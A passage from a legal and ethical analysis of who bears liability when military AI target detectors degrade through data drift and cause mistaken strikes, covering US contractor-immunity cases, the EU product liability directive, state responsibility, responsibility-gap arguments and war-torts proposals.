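*Boyle* does not say whether a contractor who discovers drift after delivery must warn the military to keep its protection. The Court included the warning condition so that contractors would have no incentive to hide risks from the officials making decisions. That reasoning seems to apply again whenever the military renews a licence or approves a new version. A developer who knows by then that the old version fails in snow, for example, should have to disclose it. The developer doesn't have to disclose a problem that the military noticed first, as it often will.

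### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system, for design defects. They argued that the negligence and the defects had both contributed to the misidentification.

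In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected the claims against both the government and the companies. The government keeps its immunity for combat activities in time of war, however careless they are. The companies have no such immunity, but the judges held that federal law blocked the claims against them too, because "no duty of reasonable care is owed to those against whom force is directed". The judges relied partly on the facts that the aircraft had left a joint civilian and military airport, was flying near a combat zone, and had not identified itself to the ship as civilian.

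This protection is much broader than *Boyle*'s because it doesn't depend on precise specifications or a warning. Under *Koohi*, a developer that hid the 24% false-alarm rate from the military could still defeat a claim by the driver's family. The family might reply that an aid truck on a public road is unlike an unidentified aircraft approaching a warship in combat, but the force was still directed at the truck.

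The soldier's case is different because an army owes some care to its own side. Soldiers can't sue the US government for injuries connected with their service, so the manufacturer may be the only possible defendant. This was true for the Marines' families in *Bentzlin*, and the court still dismissed their case.

Secrecy is another obstacle. In *Nejad v. United States*, an earlier case about the same airliner, relatives of four passengers sued the government and 12 defence contractors. The defendants argued that a trial would expose state secrets, and the trial judge held in 1989 that courts lack standards for judging whether a military took reasonable care in combat. The Ninth Circuit later took a different view in *Koohi*, holding that courts can handle damages claims arising from military operations, but that doesn't help a family whose case depends on a classified model and its logs.

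### What Hencely v. Fluor changed

In 2016, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb, who worked for a Fluor subcontractor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. He killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had stopped to question him. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's staff had let Nayeb walk around the base unescorted and borrow tools that he used to build the bomb.

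Lower courts threw out Hencely's suit under a doctrine that shielded contractors integrated into combat activities, even if they had disobeyed the military. The Supreme Court reversed that result 6–3 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* on April 22, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the lawsuit challenges. The Court allowed Hencely's suit to continue but did not decide whether Fluor had been negligent.

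*Boyle*'s three conditions still govern military equipment, but contractors can no longer rely only on having worked in a war zone. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* reports advice that they will need to link the disputed conduct closely to a specific federal policy. A developer can show that link if it lowered an alert threshold because a commander ordered it to. If it broke a contractual duty to report bad test results, it is in much the same position as Fluor.

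The decision also matters because a learned targeting system is partly a service. A developer delivers a detector much as a manufacturer sells a helicopter, but then monitors and retrains it every month, which resembles Fluor's work at Bagram. A claimant injured after data drift could therefore challenge careless monitoring or retraining as well as the original design.

The majority opinion doesn't mention *Koohi*, so the driver's family can't be sure of its position. Thomas wrote that even if combat immunity can block claims against contractors, it applies only if the challenged action can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision. Hiding a test result from the military doesn't qualify. But firing at the truck was the military's decision, and a court could still hold that nobody owed the driver a duty of care. The ruling probably helps an injured soldier more than a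 civilian whom the military attacked by mistake.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people for harm caused by defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

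Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence would help the developer of a frozen model that met its promised performance figures in August and failed in January. But the exemption doesn't apply if the defect is due to "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety" and the matter is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else.

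A developer with a contract for monthly updates would meet that definition. A developer that can't reach a classified network but can give the military a new version to install probably would too. If the military has taken over the weights and does its own retraining, the developer may have lost control, in which case missing updates would no longer count against it. The rule could therefore encourage some developers to deliver a model and end their involvement, which would make drift harder to correct.

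The developer also has a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control did not allow the defect to be discovered. In the earlier example of soldiers who attach patches to civilian vans, this defence could apply to the strike on day 3, when nobody outside the enemy force knew of the trick. It would be much weaker on day 30, after an inspection team had confirmed the trick. The existence of a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

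Claimants also get help proving their case. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer fails to do so. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The developer can rebut either presumption. But it only has to disclose evidence at its own disposal, and the images from a strike usually belong to the military.

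The directive has no exclusion for military products. Its listed exclusions are for nuclear accidents covered by treaties and for free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a detector to a member state's army therefore seems to fall within it, but three limits leave many victims of war outside:

- The product must first reach the Union market, or enter use in the Union, through commercial activity. A detector sold only to the US military, or one that an army builds for itself, doesn't meet this test.
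- For a strike outside the Union, a court would first have to decide which country's law applies, and that may be the law of the place where the victim died.
- A weapon is supposed to be dangerous, so judges would have to work out what safety a bystander is entitled to expect from one.

The easiest case for a civil claim would be an accident in the military's own country, such as a drone mistaking a farmer's tractor for a practice target during an exercise in Germany.

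The EU's AI Act, which regulates the safety of AI systems, excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The directive has no such exclusion, which gives a court some reason to read it as covering weapons. The AI Act's exclusion still makes claims harder. Under the directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the injury in question. Because the Act's rules don't apply to a purely military detector, a claimant can't use them to establish that presumption.

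### How contracts divide the risk

The contract between a military and a developer determines what they owe each other, but it doesn't bind victims or their families. The EU directive explicitly bars contracts from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person. In the United States, the contract indirectly affects victims' claims because it usually contains the specifications on which the *Boyle* defence depends.

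A long-standing clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's procurement rulebook, requires sellers of commercial products to warrant that they are fit for the purpose described in the contract. Unless an express warranty says otherwise, the seller is not liable to the government for consequential damages from defects in items the government has accepted. The warranty's coverage of a learned targeting system depends heavily on how the contract describes the system's purpose. "Detecting military vehicles" might include detecting them in winter, while "detecting military vehicles in desert imagery from April to September" does not.

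Public Law 85-804, a 1958 US statute, lets the Pentagon indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous risks, which means promising to cover their losses. Victims can then receive compensation from public funds, but the promise weakens the developer's reason to be careful unless it excludes serious misconduct.

A contract term may barely address drift. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) quotes a clause from OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon that lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. For autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, the clause refers to rigorous testing "before deployment" to ensure that they work as intended in realistic environments, but it sets no test for the months after deployment. Its broad permission could also make it harder for a developer to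 argue that the military used a model outside its agreed purpose, unless other documents state the limits.

A contract clause on drift would tie the developer's duty to update the model to evidence that the model needs it. The military might agree to run the monthly check of 69 vehicles described earlier and to send the developer the images if the model failed. The developer would then have to warn all users within a day and deliver a retrained version within a fixed period, which would not start until the military sent the images. After a mistaken strike, a court could see which side had failed to meet its obligations.

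Data rights affect who can perform such duties. Trope explains that the Pentagon's usual rights don't cover upgrades, and Toh and Ayoub add that contractors keep more intellectual property under the flexible agreements the Pentagon increasingly uses for AI prototypes. A company that keeps the exclusive right to retrain its model can charge for every update, but it will struggle to argue later that someone else was responsible for correcting drift.

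### Whether the law should shield contractors

The case for shielding contractors from liability is strongest when the military made the decision that led to the injury. If officials choose a low alert threshold because they would rather check false alarms than miss launchers, a jury shouldn't make the developer pay for that choice. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, argued that trials could also expose sensitive documents and force officers to testify about wartime policy. Contractors might also weigh a commander's orders against how a jury might rule years later.

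Alito's point about shared fault is especially relevant to drift. The military is immune, and in some states one defendant may have to pay all the compensation for an injury that several parties caused. If a court set compensation at $2 million and found a commander 80% at fault for ignoring a snow warning and the developer 20% at fault for wording it badly, the developer could owe the full amount instead of $400,000. Limiting each company to its own share would solve this problem without blocking the whole claim.

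The main argument against shielding developers from liability is that they are often the only party able to fix the model, and liability gives them a reason to do so. Outside checks on their work are weak. According to Toh and Ayoub, a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit found that the Pentagon lacked suitable staff and tools to assess whether contractors followed its AI principles, and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

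Although liability may raise prices, it can also give the military a reason to buy safer systems. Suppose one company offers a detector for $20 million with $8 million in expected claims, and a rival offers a safer one for $23 million with $2 million in expected claims. If companies have to pay claims and pass the cost on, the prices become $28 million and $25 million, which makes the safer detector cheaper. With a complete shield from liability, the prices stay at $20 million and $23 million, and victims bear the added risk if the military buys the less safe detector.

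The *Koohi* judges doubted that compensation makes sense in combat. War injures countless innocent people, they wrote, and it would be strange to compensate only those harmed by the armed forces' negligence. That is a reason for governments to run a broader compensation scheme, but a weak reason to protect a company that concealed a defect from its own military. A better rule would protect developers for choices that officials made after seeing the relevant test results, and leave developers liable for results they hid, tests they carelessly skipped and promised updates they never delivered.

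## State responsibility and harm for which no individual is to blame

Suppose the developer of the vehicle detector tested it carefully and disclosed its limits, and the commander stayed within those limits. Snow then caused the detector to misidentify an aid truck as a missile launcher, and a strike killed the driver. A court might find that no one committed a crime or was careless. The state whose forces fired may still owe reparation, because states are responsible for their conduct under separate rules.

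### Breach and attribution

The main statement of those rules is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely treat them as customary law that binds all states. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. As Bo and colleagues explain, the articles contain no general requirement of fault, so whether carelessness or intent matters depends on the obligation.

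A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it and make full reparation. In the 1928 Chorzów Factory case, an international court held that a state that breaks the law must restore, as nearly as it can, the situation that would have existed without the breach. Reisman, in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, finds the same principle in the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare and in Additional Protocol I, which both require warring parties to pay compensation for their violations.

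An army's strikes are easy to attribute to the state because soldiers are organs of the state. A strike counts as the state's act whether a person or a model selected the target, and even if no individual has been convicted.

The driver's family usually can't bring the claim itself, because international law gives the right to reparation mainly to states. The family's government decides whether to claim and what to do with the money. A state can sometimes win reparation without proving every injury. In 2022 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for wartime injuries to people, property and the environment, awarding overall sums without establishing each injury. One judge described these sums as "snatched from thin air", according to Abraham in *Frameworks for Accountability*. For territory that Uganda had occupied,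 the court put most of the burden of proof on Uganda. A similar approach would help victims of drift, since a series of mistaken strikes can show a clear pattern even if no single strike left a usable record.

### When a developer's conduct counts as the state's

A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, if it exercises governmental authority, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. Bo and colleagues give the example of a private developer who works on a state project to build a weapon that can't be directed at a specific military target. The army's purchase of a company's product does not by itself make the company's conduct the state's.

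Under this test, the choices of NGA employees who build a model for Maven are the state's own. A contractor who retrains a detector on the images and classes that an officer specifies is arguably acting on the state's instructions, but a company that develops a detector by itself and sells it as a standard product is not.

Even then, the state may have breached duties of its own, for instance by failing to review the weapon or to take reasonable steps to prevent violations by private developers. These duties are hard to enforce because they require effort rather than a particular result, states have agreed on few measures of how much effort is enough, and when a poor review leads to no harm, there is no injured state to complain. Claimants will usually do better relying on the strike itself, because it is the army's act whoever built the detector.

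Whether the developer's conduct can be attributed to its home state matters more when that state supplies another. A state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act can be responsible for that help. This could cover a government that keeps sending updates to an ally it knows is attacking every vehicle the detector flags. Lawyers disagree about whether the supplying state must intend the violation or need only contribute materially to it.

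### Whether a reasonable mistake breaches the law

A state owes reparation for a strike only if the strike broke a rule, and it is unsettled whether a strike made by honest, reasonable mistake does. Under Additional Protocol I, civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Some lawyers read this as covering only deliberate attacks, so an operator who sincerely mistakes a water truck for a launcher doesn't breach it. Others argue that the ban on indiscriminate attacks has no such limit, and that an attacker who is reckless about what a target is can breach it. The proportionality rule concerns the civilian harm an attacker should expect, so harm from an error nobody expected doesn't necessarily breach it.

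At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States maintains that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those "due to malfunction". The two positions may be closer than they look, because the Swiss wording refers to unlawful acts and leaves open when a malfunction makes an attack unlawful.

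State responsibility therefore depends largely on the duty to take feasible precautions, meaning those that are practicable or practically possible. Many lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, as under the Rendulic Rule. The first strike after an undetected change in the data may meet that standard, but continued use of the system is harder to defend once there is evidence of drift.

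Suppose a commander thinks there is a 10% chance that the brigade in the running example has left. If it has, 27% of the detector's alerts are correct, down from 82%. Inspectors then check five randomly chosen alerts and find that only one is correct. The chance of that result is about 38% if the brigade has left and 0.4% if it has not. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it has left rises from 10% to about 91%. A commander who keeps attacking on single alerts can no longer claim to be honestly surprised when the next target is wrong. The commander could feasibly require a second source or stop using the detector.

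Bo and colleagues suggest that technical indicators may be a better basis for attacking objects that are military by nature, such as a base, than objects that are military only because of their use. A bread van is a military object only while it is used for something like carrying army fuel, so an alert alone is a much weaker justification for attacking it than for attacking a base.

A force that never checks for drift, and so never finds evidence of it, is a harder case. If the duty to take precautions begins only with each attack, such a force might keep making mistakes that each look reasonable. But Additional Protocol I also requires "constant care" throughout military operations, and some lawyers extend this to the phases before an attack. On that reading, using a detector for months with no way of noticing drift could itself be a breach. That reading is better because otherwise a state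 could reduce its responsibility by remaining ignorant.

### The responsibility-gap argument

If the mistake was reasonable and broke no rule, there may be nobody to blame at all. The philosophical argument about such cases dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, reasoned as follows:

1. People are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose differently.
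2. A machine's manual normally transfers control to the operator. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can fully predict or control it.
4. Nobody can therefore fairly be held responsible for some of its acts.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how it works.

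A frozen model doesn't change its rules, so the third step does not apply directly. But Matthias adds that people can learn what a neural network has stored only by testing it. A developer can therefore know that a detector is fixed without knowing how it will treat icy trucks. GIGA (2026), a policy paper from a Hamburg research institute that describes an "accountability void", overlooks this problem when it claims that the performance of systems trained before deployment stays constant in operation. Their parameters stay constant, but the share of alerts that are correct can still fall, as it did when the brigade left.

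Matthias also accepts, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly disclosing its dangers. His argument therefore doesn't excuse a developer who hides a 24% false-alarm rate on heavy trucks. He undervalues performance statistics when he dismisses them because they can't guarantee that a particular machine won't err. An error rate can't identify the next truck the detector will misread, but it can show whether using the detector is justified and which precautions it needs.

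Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not predict or control the decision, its commander did not make it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow objects to holding officers "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

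Drift differs from the bombing in Sparrow's example because it causes targeting errors, such as misreading a truck, and he stipulates that the bombing involved none. He accepts that a merely unpredictable weapon is comparable to long-range artillery, where an officer who fires accepts the risk that shells will miss. He also writes that if a weapon's makers disclose that it may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who deploy it. By this reasoning, someone is usually still responsible for the decision to use a present-day detector that drifts. But a gunner who took every reasonable care doesn't deserve blame for a stray shell, and the same may be true of a commander whose detector drifts.

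### Three replies, tested on a reasonable deployment

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that using the detector lowers mistaken strikes from 12 to 10 per 1,000 civilian trucks. Its developer tested it in snow, and the unit checks a random sample of alerts every month. In the second week of January, an unusual glaze of ice makes a truck look like a launcher. The operator's second source is also wrong, and a strike kills the driver before the next monthly check.

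One reply to the responsibility gap is that people who deploy a system knowing it will sometimes fail are to blame when it does. This is true of a commander who skips the monthly checks or takes a desert detector into the snow, but not here, because the deployment was expected to save lives and the unit took sensible precautions. The commander is answerable for the decision to accept the risk, but a justified decision can still end badly. Once the error becomes known, the argument applies again, because the unit decides each day whether to keep using the detector.

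In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by locating responsibility in the military chain of command as a whole. This is convincing when several people each had a small lapse, but if nobody lapsed, there is no blame to share. Even then, the arrangement can be unreasonable although each part of it seems acceptable. Suppose six offices each accept a 2% yearly chance of missing a dangerous change, and a single miss is enough to cause a mistaken strike. The combined chance is about 11%. Whoever designed the arrangement should have calculated that figure, even though no office chose it. Participants in Bo and colleagues' workshop described this duty as a state's "meta-responsibility" to set up a proper chain of command and control.

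Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person agree in advance to answer for harm nobody could predict, in exchange for the prestige of an office. In the January case, that officer could have to explain the strike to the family, arrange payment and report what the force has changed. The agreement works as a way of assigning duties, but it can't make the officer guilty, and punishing them would repeat the unfairness that Matthias and Sparrow object to.

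So a small gap in blame remains after a reasonable deployment, as it does after honest human mistakes, but victims can still receive redress. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. Even if that is right, the driver's family still needs an explanation and support.

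### Blame that falls on the nearest operator

After a death, people often want someone to blame, and the operator made the last visible decision. Devitt (2022) warns that operators may become "moral crumple zones", absorbing blame for a system they barely control as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Devitt also calls them "cooked apples", meaning good soldiers whom the military has put in a position where they can't make good decisions. Devitt argues that society is likely to punish them while the people who create, deploy and maintain the system face little accountability. The Uber case in Arizona fits this pattern, since prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company.

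Devitt holds that people are blameworthy only if they understood their situation, could have intervened, and were free to decide. An operator facing a drifting detector may meet none of these conditions. The screen shows a score of 0.9, but after the brigade's departure the true chance is 42%. The operator has 20 seconds to check and may have orders to approve anything above the threshold. An operator who had a clear warning on the screen and enough time to act on it is much more to blame, and shouldn't be able to use the software as an excuse.

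Investigators can assign blame more fairly by asking what the operator could see and do, and then asking the same about the people who set the pace, threshold and training. Devitt proposes assessing AI as a workplace hazard and asking staff how responsible they feel for targeting decisions. Their answers could also help detect drift. If analysts start reporting that they approve alerts they can't check, their commander learns of a possible problem before anyone has inspected the wreckage from a strike.

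### War torts

In *War Torts*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposes making states pay for harm even if no individual is guilty. War crimes require wilful conduct, which an accident involving an autonomous weapon may lack. In domestic law, a tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can seek compensation without a criminal conviction. Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of international humanitarian law that makes a state responsible.

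She would make states pay because they can afford to and because they decide how their forces design and use weapons. For autonomous weapons, she favours strict liability, under which a state pays even if it was careful. Victims could rarely prove who had been careless with such a complex system. Under a negligence rule, a careful state would also owe nothing, no matter how often it used a dangerous weapon. Strict liability gives the state a reason to use the weapon less in conditions such as snow.

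Separating payment from guilt might also make states more willing to pay. The United States offered compensation soon after shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, and in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault. American forces also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007, without either state having to win a case.

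The 2016 proposal has two weaknesses in cases of drift. If a reasonable mistake violates no rule, it isn't a war tort under Crootof's definition, even with strict liability. Strict liability also covers only autonomous weapons, so a state could avoid it by having a person glance at each alert and approve it.

In *War Torts*, a later article with the same main title, Crootof (2022) proposes that states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts, whatever the weapon. This would remove both problems, and the driver's family would no longer have to show that the commander was unreasonable or that the detector had drifted.

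Abraham objects that this version covers too much. International humanitarian law permits some civilian harm in attacks on military targets, and Abraham argues that the proposal would treat the same harm as both permissible and wrongful. Crootof compares the proposal with peacetime rules under which a person may own a dog but must pay if it bites. Abraham replies that people in peacetime generally may not injure others without consent or authority, whereas war permits a great deal of injury. Abraham also criticises Crootof for leaving open whether civilians or only their governments could claim. If only governments could, whether a victim receives anything might depend on politics.

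The objection about wrongfulness is strong against a court that declares every civilian death a wrong, but much weaker against an administrative fund that pays without making that finding. Crootof has suggested combining a fault-based procedure with a no-fault one, and Abraham accepts that this would ease some of the concerns. In a drift case, the no-fault procedure could pay the victim's family promptly while investigators take months to replay the images.

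War torts remain a proposal. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, argues for a lasting means of compensation rather than a separate institution for each crisis, such as the claims commission then proposed for Ukraine. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) instead argues that civilians should be able to sue states in tort and rejects the policy reasons for states' near-total immunity.

### Who pays, and what they will want to know

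Legislators could instead make developers strictly liable. Rethinking SLIC considers this option for programmers and manufacturers because strict liability requires no proof of fault. In the United States, such liability would first have to overcome the protections for military contractors.

Strict liability would encourage developers to look for weaknesses in their systems that a court might never have noticed. But a developer doesn't choose where the army uses its detector, and may never see an image from the field. It would therefore need a defence for use outside the detector's stated limits, but it could then set those limits so narrowly that they exclude most wartime conditions. A developer that can't obtain field data might raise its price or stop supporting old models.

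The effect on monitoring also depends on how many mistakes are discovered. Suppose a detector leads to four mistaken strikes a year, each causing $2 million in losses, and a $3 million monitor would prevent two of them. The monitor is worth buying because it avoids $4 million in losses.

| Rule | Yearly cost to the payer without the monitor | Yearly cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every strike acknowledged | $8 million | $3 million + $4 million = $7 million |
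| Strict liability, half of the strikes acknowledged | $4 million | $3 million + $2 million = $5 million |
| Liability for carelessness, which victims of unmonitored strikes can prove in a quarter of cases | $2 million | At least $3 million |

Only the payer in the top row saves money by buying the monitor. A monitor may even increase the compensation a payer must pay, by revealing mistakes that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims must still show whose strike it was. Secrecy like that surrounding the Minab investigation would therefore weaken a war-torts regime as well as a criminal case.

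Each rule also affects what developers and states disclose. A developer liable only for carelessness has good reason to warn its customer, because the warning is a defence, but it may prefer not to receive reports of failures. Under strict liability, those reports help the developer reduce future claims, while a warning protects it only if the law recognises a defence for misuse. A state that pays only for breaches of the law may fear that admitting a mistake will look like admitting a crime. If it pays regardless, it can admit the mistake more easily, but it still saves money by concealing the strike.

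The most promising arrangement for harm caused by drift would make the state pay the victims first, without proof of fault, and let it recover the money from a developer that hid test results or failed to deliver a promised update. The state controls where the detector is used and usually holds the images and logs. If it can't produce them, the body deciding the claim should presume that the victims' account is correct, much as the ICJ placed the burden of proof on Uganda for harm in territory it had occupied. This presumption would give armed forces a financial reason to keep their records.
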